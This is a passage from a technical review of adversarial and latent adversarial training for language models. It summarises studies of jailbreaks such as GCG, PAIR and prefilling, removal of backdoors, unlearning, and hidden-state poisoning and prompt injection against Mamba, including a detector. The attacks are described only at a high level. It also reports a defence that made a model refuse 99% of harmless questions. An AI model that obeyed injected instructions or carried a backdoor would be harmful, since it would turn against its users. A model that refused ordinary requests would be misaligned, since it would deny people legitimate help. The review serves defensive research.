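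They also tested models on AdvGLUE, a collection of language tasks with texts altered to mislead models. BERT averaged 39.1 after further pre-training with CreAT, compared with 36.4 after ordinary pre-training of the same length and 37.6 when they used FreeLB for fine-tuning instead. As with Adversarial NLI, these scores don't measure the worst case for each model.

CreAT's objective involves a hidden state, but the method trains only on hidden states that embedding perturbations can reach. Changing the objective changes which of these states it selects, but can't make others reachable. The relaxation argument depends on covering states that the adversary can't produce through the input, so it doesn't support CreAT.

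### Searching for inconsistent states

The same separation is useful for finding failures. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, alter the input of a recurrent model but use its hidden states to decide how. At a randomly chosen time step $t$, the search tries to increase

$$\sum_\ell \big(h_{t-1}^\ell + c_t^\ell - h_t^\ell\big)$$

over the layers ℓ, with the entries of each vector added together. It raises the previous output state and the current cell state while lowering the current output state. In an LSTM, a larger cell state normally means a larger output state. For positive cell values, the search can get a high $c_t$ and a low $h_t$ only by closing the output gate. The objective contains no label, and nothing in it requires the model's answer to be wrong.

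For text, Guo and colleagues move one word's embedding along the gradient until it is closest to a different word in the vocabulary, then substitute that word. A second term in the search favors inputs that put the states into configurations earlier tests have not covered.

A language model's perplexity was 150.5 on the original sentences, 230.0 after random word substitutions, 240.1 after substitutions that followed the gradient of the loss, and 285.1 after those chosen by RNN-Test. Random substitutions thus raised perplexity by more than half as much as RNN-Test did. The loss-based search also lacked the second term in RNN-Test's objective. When that term was added, perplexity rose to 256.9, still about 28 points lower than with the inconsistency objective.

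On a speech recogniser, RNN-Test degraded the transcription of every recording, while the loss-based search degraded 90% of them. On a spelling corrector, the two methods were nearly equal. The tests were small, with only 25 sentences for the language model and 20 recordings for the speech recogniser. The result is still striking because RNN-Test's objective did at least as well as the loss without using the correct answer. However, the loss-based search took only a single step along the gradient, which makes it a weak search, and Guo and colleagues did not compare their method with a multi-step one.

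## Comparisons in large language models

Most studies of recurrent networks and small encoders measured clean error, while researchers who work on chat models usually measure how often an attack gets the model to do what its developers trained it not to do. Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training in this way on jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge. One of their experiments compared models trained on embedding perturbations alone with models trained on both embedding and latent perturbations, which gives some indication of what the latent perturbations add.

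### A push towards the harmful answer

Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmless answer $c$ that refuses it, and a harmful answer $r$ that complies. Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model write the requests, a second write the harmful answers, and a third write the refusals.

The adversary moves first, while the weights stay fixed. If $h(x)$ is the residual stream for the request, it looks for a perturbation δ that makes this loss as small as possible:

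$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid h(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid h(x)+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the adversary for making the harmful answer likely, and the second for making the refusal unlikely. PGD keeps the Euclidean length of δ within the budget.

The model then updates its weights with δ still in place, using a loss in which the two answers have changed places:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c \mid h(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(r \mid h(x)+\delta)\big)$$

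A third loss, computed on everyday chat requests without perturbation, protects ordinary behaviour. For Llama-2, it was the usual training loss on reference answers. For Llama-3, it was a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' outputs, which generally worked better.

The adversary can perturb the residual stream only at the positions of the request. The harmful answer and the refusal contain different tokens, so a perturbation at the harmful answer's positions would have no counterpart when the model trains on the refusal. Perturbations near the output can also write the next token into the state. The restriction reduces this problem because a perturbation of the request can reach most of the answer only through attention. The exception is the answer's first token, which the model predicts from the request's last position.

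In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, each with its own budget. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the perturbation at layer 30 passes through very few further layers.

If $P(c)$ is the probability of the whole answer, the second term of the attack loss, which has the form $\log(1-P)$, gives the adversary almost no useful gradient. A refusal of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of only about 0.005, so the term is already close to zero. The corresponding loss for unlearning avoids this problem by summing $\log(1-P)$ over single tokens, and the jailbreak code presumably does the same.

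Earlier latent adversarial training of language models mostly used an untargeted adversary, which only makes refusal less likely. Such an adversary can succeed by turning the output into gibberish, and a model that learns to withstand this may not withstand a push towards compliance. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, untargeted training gave similar or slightly worse protection than targeted training against most attacks. It was much worse against GCG and against prefilling, where the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer, but it reduced the model's general performance less.

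### What the latent perturbations add

The main comparison used Llama-2-7B-chat and four training methods. All four included refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer the harmless answer. One used refusal training alone. Another, R2D2, also trained on token suffixes from GCG. A third added embedding perturbations, and the fourth added both embedding and latent perturbations.

AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based token search. The many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG suffix. MT-Bench scores the quality of answers to ordinary questions. The compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. These requests were written in a similar style to the harmful ones. Results reported with an error are the mean and standard error of three training runs.

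| Measure | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding | Embedding and latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, success (%) | 0.0 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| PAIR (%) | 17.7 | 12.2 ± 5.3 | 6.5 ± 0.3 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.5 ± 0.6 |
| Prefilling (%) | 27.7 | 10.6 ± 3.9 | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 2.9 ± 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt (%) | 8.2 | 11.1 ± 5.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
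| GCG (%) | 16.8 | 21.0 ± 10.4 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Many-shot (%) | 20.8 | 10.2 ± 5.1 | 2.6 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MMLU (%) | 46.4 | 45.6 ± 1.2 | 44.1 ± 0.1 | 44.8 ± 0.3 | 45.4 ± 0.1 |
| MT-Bench (0 to 1) | 0.633 | 0.632 ± 0.045 | 0.569 ± 0.029 | 0.622 ± 0.002 | 0.586 ± 0.007 |
| Compliance (%) | 97.6 | 93.6 ± 3.5 | 93.8 ± 2.1 | 94.4 ± 2.8 | 96.2 ± 1.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the embedding perturbations. Averaged over the six attacks, the success rate was 11.2% after refusal training alone, 1.7% with embedding perturbations, and 1.1% with both embedding and latent perturbations.

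The latent perturbations lowered the success rate for five of the attacks, and the sixth was already at zero. But most of these differences are well within the noise. The difference is 0.5 points for PAIR, with a standard error of about 1.3, and 1.4 points for prefilling, with a standard error of about 2.5. Only the GCG difference, 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.5, is more than two standard errors. Three runs per method are too few to estimate a standard error well, and one such result among six attacks isn't strong evidence.

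Latent perturbations have a mixed effect on usefulness. MMLU rose by 0.6 points, a little under two standard errors, while MT-Bench fell by 0.036, about five standard errors. The decline in MT-Bench is therefore the clearest difference between the two methods.

Errors by the automatic grader could also matter at such low rates. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the answers themselves and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks the grader had labelled successful had failed. A second grader labelled more attacks successful but ranked the training methods similarly.

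The small improvement, if real, might have nothing to do with depth. The combined adversary could perturb five places in the network, each with its own budget, while the embedding adversary could perturb only one. A larger budget on the embeddings might have produced the same improvement, but the experiment did not include that run or one with latent perturbations alone.

R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while the other two adversarial methods each needed 9 times as many. In practice, training with both embedding and latent perturbations took about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2 and did at least as well on every measure except AutoPrompt. This is good evidence for searching among continuous perturbations instead of tokens, but training with embedding perturbations alone has nearly the same advantage over R2D2.

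These success rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. In Fu and Wang's experiments, GCG still succeeded 23.6% of the time against a Llama-2-7B trained on embedding perturbations, compared with 1.9% here. The two teams used different training data, attack settings and graders, and these differences evidently mattered far more than adding latent perturbations.

### Llama-3 without an embedding-only run

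Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but compared only refusal training and the combined method. Adding embedding and latent perturbations lowered the success rate of PAIR from 14.3% to 3.3%, of prefilling from 13.5% to 6.8% and of GCG from 3.9% to 0.9%. Because they trained no model with embedding perturbations alone, these results don't show how much the latent perturbations contributed.

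MMLU fell to 61.3%, from 63.9% after refusal training. The standard error of the 61.3% figure is 0.9 points, so the loss is probably real. It is also larger than one would expect from the paper's description of the side effects as minimal. MT-Bench and the compliance rate hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B allow a rough comparison of latent and embedding training. Latent training did slightly better against GCG but worse against PAIR and removal of the refusal direction. The last result is surprising because that attack acts on hidden states, where latent training should help most.

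After combined training, prefilling was the most successful of the six attacks on both Llama models. This may be because the training adversary perturbs only the request, whereas prefilling puts text in the answer. The defence loss gives some protection because it lowers the probability of each harmful token given the harmful tokens before it, but it does this only for the harmful answers in the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand and found it relatively difficult, but some requests framed as innocent curiosity worked.

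### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Backdoors are a better test of the relaxation argument, because a latent perturbation there is meant to stand in for an unknown input. Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models from a public competition, each of which gives harmful answers when a particular keyword appears. They assumed that a defender knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't know the keyword.

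Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The adversary uses the same loss with the answers swapped:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(r \mid h(x)+\delta)}{P^*(r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(c \mid h(x)+\delta)}{P^*(c \mid x)}\right)$$

$P^*$ is the probability under a frozen, unperturbed copy of the model, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change from that copy. The adversary therefore tries to raise the probability of the harmful answer relative to the harmless one. It perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The prompts and answers came from an ordinary preference dataset and did not contain the triggers.

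A separate reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table lists the average scores, and its last column shows the score of the latently trained models when the trigger is absent.

| Backdoored model | Trigger, original | Trigger, DPO | Trigger, DPO with latent training | No trigger, DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | 3.08 |
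| 2 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| 3 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| 4 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| 5 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent training had a large effect on every model. DPO alone raised the scores of models 2, 3 and 5 by several points, but all five models still scored below zero.

The gap between a model's scores with and without the trigger measures the backdoor better than either score alone, because a trigger with no effect would leave no gap. On average, the gap was 11.5 points in the original models, 10.3 after DPO and 2.0 after DPO with latent training, which removed about five-sixths of the trigger's effect. In model 4, the gap fell only by about half, from 8.0 to 3.9 points, so that backdoor had not gone away. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the reward model scores prompts that contain an odd string.

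Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with prompts containing approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed. The average score with the real trigger was then −5.0 for DPO and 2.6 for DPO with latent training. Latent training without any clue to the trigger had reached 1.9, far better than DPO with approximate triggers. This is probably the best evidence so far that perturbing the hidden state can replace an input the defender doesn't have.

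The evidence has limits, however. The adversary needed examples of the harmful behaviour to aim for. The triggers were short keywords, which a model can recognise easily, unlike the factors of RSA-2048. The experiments didn't test embedding perturbations, so the result supports training on continuous perturbations but doesn't show that they have to be applied to layers after the embeddings.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training solves the problem of "sleeper agents", backdoored models on which ordinary adversarial training had failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it. But they tested the five competition models, not those sleeper agents, so their experiment does not establish the claim.

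Latent training usually had small side effects, lowering MMLU scores by slightly less than one point compared with DPO alone. The exception was model 5 with the approximate triggers, where the score fell from 46.4% to 44.1%.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is meant to remove some knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Here the adversary looks for a perturbation that makes the model reproduce the text it is supposed to forget, and the model is trained not to reproduce that text even when perturbed.

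One experiment tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 graded how much the model's continuations revealed about them, giving full credit for a detail unique to the books and a fifth for one merely typical of them. The original model scored 0.533, compared with 0.042 after unlearning without an adversary and 0.027 after latent training. The gap between the two methods was larger when the prompt contained a summary of the series (0.116 and 0.039) and when the questions were in Spanish (0.038 and 0.012). MMLU accuracy was 45.6% after unlearning without an adversary and 43.9% after latent training.

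Another experiment removed potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from the model Zephyr-7B by combining latent training with two existing methods, gradient ascent and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Gradient ascent trains the model to give low probability to the text it should forget. RMU trains it to turn the hidden states for that text into a fixed random vector.

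The tests were multiple-choice questions on which random guessing would score 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues then checked whether the knowledge was really gone by retraining each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten text and taking the best score reached during retraining.

| Method | Biology (%) | Biology, after retraining (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Cybersecurity, after retraining (%) | MMLU (%) |
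|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5 | – | 43.2 | – | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 37.4 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 48.0 |
| Gradient ascent with latent training | 26.9 | 55.4 | 29.6 | 40.0 | 56.6 |
| RMU | 31.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 59.2 |
| RMU with latent training | 25.0 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 58.0 |

Latent training lowered every score on the forgotten subjects, although the difference was tiny for gradient ascent on cybersecurity. It also helped gradient ascent preserve general knowledge, raising the MMLU score from 48.0% to 56.6%, but it lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points when used with RMU.

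The claim that latent training makes models more resistant to relearning is weaker than it looks, because the latently trained models had lost more performance before retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues report that retraining on two examples recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it. In percentage points, however, the average recovery was nearly the same, at 15.7 without latent training and 15.9 with it. The latently trained models ended up lower because they started lower.

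### Low attack success and excessive refusal

A defence can achieve low attack success rates by refusing nearly everything. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, found this when they applied ordinary targeted latent training to Qwen3-8B. The original model refused 53% of 1,000 harmless questions that look toxic, and the latently trained model refused 99%. The questions were chosen because chat models often refuse them.

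This differs sharply from the 96.2% compliance rate in the Llama-2 experiment. The difference may come from the questions, since the earlier ones were not chosen to be hard to distinguish from harmful ones. It may also come from the training, since the two teams used different models and settings. Either way, MMLU would not reveal the problem, because its questions are unlikely to trigger refusals.

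Merzouk and colleagues replace the harmful requests used in standard latent adversarial training with 66 statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people". They train the model to answer that it does not agree, while an adversary perturbs its hidden representations to push it towards agreement. The method needs no extra training on ordinary chat. The standard method used 4,947 harmful prompts, about 75 times the number of statements, plus some 165,000 ordinary prompts.

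On Qwen3-8B, the new method brought the success rates of direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak close to zero, but the model refused 66% of the harmless questions. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary latent training still did slightly better on some attacks. Merzouk and colleagues stopped ordinary latent training as soon as general performance began to fall, so neither comparison shows what it can do at its best. They note that its attack success rates are therefore higher than in the original paper.

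It isn't clear that the personality traits themselves explain the protection. Training also reduced attack success when it used shuffled answers, traits unrelated to safety, or inverted labels that taught the model to agree with statements like "I insult people". These variants severely damaged general performance. When each variant had reached a success rate of 5% or less on direct requests, the original version scored at least 19% higher than any of them on a short form of MMLU. Almost any training of this kind will eventually stop the model from giving harmful answers if it is strong enough, but the right statements seem to reduce the damage to general performance.

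The results for Mistral-7B, which starts with much weaker safety training, also show why each attack needs to be checked against the others. The success rates after eight training steps were as follows.

| Attack | Original (%) | After training on personality statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79 | 33 |
| GCG | 78 | 3 |
| AutoDAN | 81 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 74 | 1 |
| PAIR | 73 | 25 |
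| TAP | 68 | 17 |

AutoDAN works from jailbreak templates, and TAP, like PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request. All five attacks now did worse than making the request directly. An attacker can always do that instead, so the model's worst-case failure rate is at least 33%, and the low figures for GCG and AutoPrompt are little evidence of its robustness. Merzouk and colleagues report an average reduction of 82%, which depends heavily on those two attacks. They present the run as a lower bound on what the method can achieve, because they did not train for longer or adjust the settings for this model.

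### Which layers and how large a budget

There is little direct evidence on which layer to perturb. Merzouk and colleagues restricted the adversary to one layer of Qwen3-8B at a time and found that perturbing a layer from 8 to 16 reduced attack success the most. Perturbing only the embeddings or only the final layers was much less effective. They attribute this to the middle layers representing abstract traits, after the model has processed the wording and before it has determined its output.

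Differences in scale might also contribute. Residual vectors tend to get longer with depth, so a fixed budget is small relative to the vectors at the final layers. This can't easily explain why the embeddings did poorly, since the same budget is relatively large there. Merzouk and colleagues describe the comparison only in words and don't say whether they adjusted the budget for each layer.

Embedding perturbations gave a weak result in the Qwen model but provided nearly all the protection in the Llama-2 models. The training data may explain the difference, since the Llama-2 models trained on harmful requests and refusals, while the Qwen model trained on statements about personality. A perturbed embedding may be a reasonable substitute for a jailbreak's tokens but have little to do with whether the model agrees that it insults people.

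Other studies chose different depths. For their film-review classifiers, He and colleagues perturbed layer 8 of Qwen-2.5-3B in ordinary latent training and layer 18 in their method that needs less compute. Layer 8 is at the edge of the range that worked best for Qwen3-8B. With RMU, Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by perturbing the layer just before the one where the method redirects the hidden states. When they perturbed one layer earlier than that, they had to use a smaller budget, or the adversary prevented the model from unlearning at all. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the task and on where the training changes the model.

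Perturbing several layers at once reduces the need to choose a single layer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. In Merzouk and colleagues' experiments, perturbing the embeddings and four layers together took fewer training steps to reach a given attack success rate than perturbing any single layer. But each layer has its own perturbation budget, so adding layers also makes the adversary stronger.

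The two teams disagree about how much the budget's size matters. Sheshadri and colleagues found it influential and searched for a suitable value in every experiment. Merzouk and colleagues report that attack success kept falling as the budget grew, but only slightly beyond a radius of 1. They used a radius of 6 for all three models without adjusting it. However, they measured attack success, whereas too large a budget would be more likely to reduce usefulness or cause excessive refusal.

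The shape of the budget may matter too. In the Harry Potter experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried replacing the round ball with one rescaled by the full covariance of the hidden states. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the hidden states for the books and for versions rewritten without their distinctive details. They then applied the budget in coordinates rescaled so that the variation is equal in every direction.

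The rescaled perturbations were less effective than the round ball, but MMLU did not fall. Latent training reduced the familiarity score from 0.058 to 0.050 with the rescaled perturbations and from 0.042 to 0.027 with the round ball. When the prompt included a summary of the series, the score fell from 0.130 to 0.119 with the rescaled perturbations and from 0.116 to 0.039 with the round ball. MMLU was 0.8 points higher with rescaled latent training than without it, whereas the round ball had lowered it by 1.7 points. This would be expected if some of the round ball's benefit came from states outside the usual range of the data. But the rescaled runs also trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which could account for much of the difference.

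## Robustness to changes of context

A model can fail on a familiar word because the words around it have changed. Suppose an LSTM labels names in news text, and "Romania" is always a place in its training data. In the test sentence "Radio Romania news headlines :", the word is part of an organisation's name. This is a contextual shift, in which the surrounding sequence changes but the item to be judged or recalled stays the same.

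The right answer sometimes depends on the context. For example, "Romania" needs a different label after "Radio", but a fact at the start of a document stays true whatever text follows it. In adversarial training, a model learns to give the same output under every perturbation within the budget, so the method suits facts like this better than labels that depend on context.

### Why embedding perturbations resemble word swaps

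*Enhance Robustness of Sequence Labelling with Masked Adversarial Training* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares embedding perturbations to replacing words with close neighbours in embedding space. Its example is "I went to Massachusetts by car", where the model has to label "Massachusetts" as a place. A model trained on embedding perturbations should also label "Connecticut" correctly, because it has a similar embedding. The model will probably fail on "Kiyomizu-Dera", a temple in Kyoto, although a person could tell from "went to" that it is a place.

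The perturbations are much smaller than the change from replacing a word with one that has a similar embedding. *SeqVAT* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) uses embeddings of 300 numbers, each normalised to a variance of 1, so two randomly chosen words are typically $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$ apart. Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are still about 11 apart, while the total perturbation for a whole sentence is limited to 0.4. Replacing the five words around "Massachusetts" would move the sentence's embeddings by about 55, or 137 times that limit. A new context can also have a different length and word order, which a perturbation at fixed positions can't reproduce.

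Both of these papers perturb only embeddings. Perturbing hidden states might work better. In a recurrent labeller, the context affects a word's label largely through the hidden state at that word, so perturbing that state could in principle simulate a different context.

### Masking the word to be labelled

Chen, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that embedding perturbations help text classification but add little to two labelling tasks, named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations) and chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases). They therefore hide some words so that the model has to use the context.

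For each batch, the program first computes the worst-case perturbations $d_w$ and $d_c$ of the word and character embeddings with one gradient step. It then selects 6% of the sentences at random and picks one word in each. In 90% of cases it replaces the word with a mask symbol, and otherwise with another word, preferring words that are somewhat similar but not close neighbours. Training minimises

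$$L(y;\, w, c) + 0.6\, L(y;\, w' + d_w,\, c' + d_c)$$

where $w$ and $c$ are the original embeddings, $w'$ and $c'$ are those after masking, and $y$ contains the correct labels. The model therefore has to label the hidden word correctly while the perturbation affects the rest of the sentence.

SeqVAT addresses a different problem, the difficulty of using virtual adversarial training with a conditional random field (CRF). The labellers in both papers end in a CRF, which scores whole label sequences and so accounts for which labels tend to follow each other. Virtual adversarial training compares the output distributions on clean and perturbed text, but a ten-word sentence with nine possible labels per word has about 3.5 billion possible label sequences, too many to compare one by one. Earlier work compared the labels word by word instead, which ignores the CRF.

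SeqVAT finds the $k$ most likely label sequences for the clean sentence and puts all the others into one remaining category:

$$P' = \Big(p_1, \dots, p_k,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\Big)$$

It then uses a single power iteration to look for the perturbation that changes these $k+1$ probabilities most. Chen, Ruan and colleagues set $k$ to 3 for the public datasets. With $k$ this small, the matrix of second derivatives has at most three nonzero eigenvalues, so one iteration is more reasonable than it would be for the full distribution. But the training can't account for a perturbation that only moves probability between sequences in the remaining category.

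Both papers report the same baseline scores, so their results are fairly comparable. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of real items found. Cross-view training teaches a model to make the same predictions from part of a sentence as from the whole. None of these runs used unlabelled text.

| Training | Entity recognition (F1) | Chunking (F1) |
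|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.20 | 95.18 |
| Masking alone | 91.35 | 95.24 |
| Cross-view | 91.47 | 95.26 |
| Embeddings, virtual adversarial | 91.55 | 95.21 |
| Embeddings, adversarial | 91.63 | 95.30 |
| SeqVAT | 91.76 | 95.45 |
| Masked adversarial | 92.12 | 95.47 |

Masking and perturbations seem to reinforce each other. On entity recognition, masking alone added 0.15 points, perturbations alone added 0.43, and the two together added 0.92. Choosing substitute words carefully probably mattered little. It affected only about one sentence in 167, and choosing substitutes at random gave a score of 92.04, a difference within the variation between runs.

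SeqVAT performs only slightly better than ordinary adversarial training when using labelled data alone. With additional unlabelled text, it scored 92.27 on entity recognition and 96.34 on chunking, compared with 91.70 and 96.12 for word-by-word virtual adversarial training.

These scores come from standard test sets, and SeqVAT's other results come from an in-house dataset of requests to a voice assistant. Neither paper systematically tests known words in new contexts. Chen, Liu and colleagues report results for the reverse case, unseen words in familiar contexts, where entity recognition scored 95.12 with masked training and 94.73 with embedding perturbations alone. But a model that relies more on context may handle new words better and still be more easily misled by an unusual context.

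The paper's only example of a contextual shift is "Radio Romania". In the training data, "Radio" appeared only in organisation names and "Romania" only as a place, and the two words never appeared together. The model with ordinary training and the model trained with embedding perturbations both labelled the phrase incorrectly, while the model with masked training gave the correct labels a probability above 0.8. This is the result the method is meant to achieve, but the evidence is a single sentence that the researchers selected.

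### Inserted text that overwrites the state

In other tasks, the new context should not change the answer, but the model fails because it no longer has the information it needs. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) inserted short phrases into long prompts and found that Mamba became worse at answering questions about the text before the phrases.

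Mamba's state has a fixed size, and at each step the model multiplies the old state by a factor that depends on the current token:

$$\bar A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t))$$

The softplus function keeps the step size $\Delta_t$ positive, and $A$ is negative in a stable model. If $A = -1$, a token with a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a token with a step size of 3 keeps only 5%. Anyone who can choose tokens therefore has some control over how quickly the model forgets. Unlike a transformer, a pure Mamba model can't access the earlier tokens again.

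Suppose every token in the phrase multiplies the old state by a factor of at most ρ < 1. After $L$ tokens, the old state contributes at most $\rho^L \|h\|$. If the last token adds a vector of length $m$, this vector is larger than what remains of the old state once

$$L > \frac{\log(\|h\|/m)}{-\log \rho}$$

If the state is ten times as long as the new vector, four tokens are enough when ρ is 0.5, and 22 are enough when ρ is 0.9.

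The inequality shows only that the old contribution has become small compared with the new one. Later layers may still be able to read it, so "overwriting" overstates the result. Ordinary text also shrinks the old state, through the same contraction that keeps errors from growing in a stable state-space model.

Le Mercier and colleagues searched for six-token strings that would make the state in Mamba's first block nearly the same with and without the preceding text. The best string achieved a cosine similarity of 0.997 between the two states. Yet most strings from a stronger search for the same effect harmed the model's answers less than the handwritten phrases did, so erasing the first block's state is evidently not enough to cause that much harm.

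### Retrieval after an inserted phrase

The benchmark, RoBench-25, uses the abstracts of 120 machine-learning papers from 2025, each with two true-or-false questions. A prompt contains one target abstract, then an inserted phrase or nothing, then up to six other abstracts and the questions. The score is

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

so guessing scores 0 and perfect recall scores 1.

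The table shows results for seven handwritten phrases. Six abstracts follow the phrase, and a reminder to remember the target abstract comes before the question. Jamba-1.7-Mini and Nemotron-3-Nano are hybrids that combine state-space layers with attention. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Type | No phrase | Average with a phrase | Lowest with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
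| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.083 |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | State-space | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba's recall was weak even without a phrase. It answered 61.5% of the questions correctly across all versions of the prompt. Five of the seven phrases lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two had no significant effect.

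The comparison with transformers doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its score was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall. SmolLM3 had a perfect score but, unlike Mamba, it was instruction-trained. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable instruction-trained Mamba model was available. They instead base the claim on the mechanism, which is plausible.

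Mamba-2 was robust to the seven phrases but not to phrases designed for it. Le Mercier and colleagues used another language model to propose phrases and revise them based on the resulting scores. Of 95 phrases, 37 brought Mamba-2's score to zero. Accuracy fell from about 56% to about 46% with the phrases they highlight, but this somewhat exaggerates the effect because the search selected phrases by their scores on the same questions.

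The form of a phrase mattered more than its meaning. The most effective phrases imitated an answer the model had already given. On the original Mamba, one such phrase lowered the score by 7.5 points, and a version with the opposite meaning still lowered it by 5.4. This may be because the model has learned to drop earlier details when a passage appears to be finished, which would be sensible in ordinary text.

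A similar search on the original Mamba also exploited a fault in the scoring. Certain punctuation caused the scoring program to cut off the first letter of the model's answer and mark it wrong. One of the seven phrases appeared to reduce accuracy to zero, but accuracy was actually 59.7%. Le Mercier and colleagues found the fault and excluded 38 of the search's 146 phrases. Accuracy near zero on true-or-false questions is suspicious because guessing gives 50%.

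### Hybrids and the end-of-document marker

The attention layers seem to protect the hybrids. None of the seven phrases changed Jamba's score, although seven-eighths of its blocks are Mamba blocks. Only one phrase noticeably lowered Nemotron's score.

An optimised string containing the end-of-document marker reduced the scores of Jamba, Mamba and the transformer Pythia to zero, so Le Mercier and colleagues don't attribute the effect to recurrence alone. The scoring fault may have contributed, since they flag Mamba's zero score for the marker alone as an error of this kind in their appendix. Nemotron scored 0.958 with the marker.

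They base their case against hybrids on prompt injection instead, where someone hides an instruction in a document the model has to process. Adding a combination of distracting phrases before the instruction raised the attack's success score from 0.490 to 0.743 on Jamba, and from 0.403 to 0.510 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.3-70B, the score fell from 0.272 to 0.165.

This is weak evidence that recurrence is responsible. The combination includes a request to ignore earlier text, which by itself made the 70B transformer harder to attack. With only the imitation of a finished answer, the kind of phrase that harmed Mamba most, the success score rose by a factor of 1.46 on both Jamba and the 70B transformer.

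### The signal in the hidden layers

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the length of the output vector of each of Mamba's 64 blocks just after the phrase. In blocks 28 to 37, longer vectors correlated with lower retrieval scores, most strongly in block 29 (−0.97).

This figure is hard to reconcile with their corrected scores. The phrase that lengthened block 29's vector most, from 9.49 to 12.06, is one of the two that hardly affected Mamba. Mamba's accuracy with this phrase had wrongly appeared to be zero. The correlation between their published vector lengths and the scores averaged over the four versions of the prompt is only about −0.2. Without that phrase, it is about −0.76, but that is based on only seven conditions.

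A search for strings that lengthen block 29's vector provides better evidence. The best string reduced the retrieval score to 0.117, lower than six of the seven handwritten phrases did. The vector's length therefore seems related to the damage, though it isn't a reliable predictor of it.

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, built a detector that uses the same block outputs. It runs Mamba on a document and gives 200 features of each token's vectors to a set of decision trees, which classify whether the token belongs to a harmful phrase. They tested the detector on 2,483 résumés, using the original of each, a copy with harmful phrases, and a copy with harmless phrases in the same places.

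The detector's F1 score for whole documents was 99.3% when the test phrases also appeared in training, and 96.9% when the researchers held out one phrase at a time from training. When they held out whole groups of similar phrases, the scores were 94.3%, 98.3% and 82.2%. All these scores are somewhat optimistic because each uses the alarm threshold that gave the best result. The researchers used only résumés, and nobody in the study tried to write phrases that evade the detector.

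### Whether a small ball reaches an overwritten state

Latent adversarial training would cover this attack only if its ball contained the overwritten state. Take the earlier case where ρ is 0.5, the phrase has four tokens and the state $h$ has length 10. The phrase leaves $h/16$ of the old state. If it also adds a vector of length 1 at right angles, the new state is

$$\sqrt{(10 - 0.625)^2 + 1^2} \approx 9.4$$

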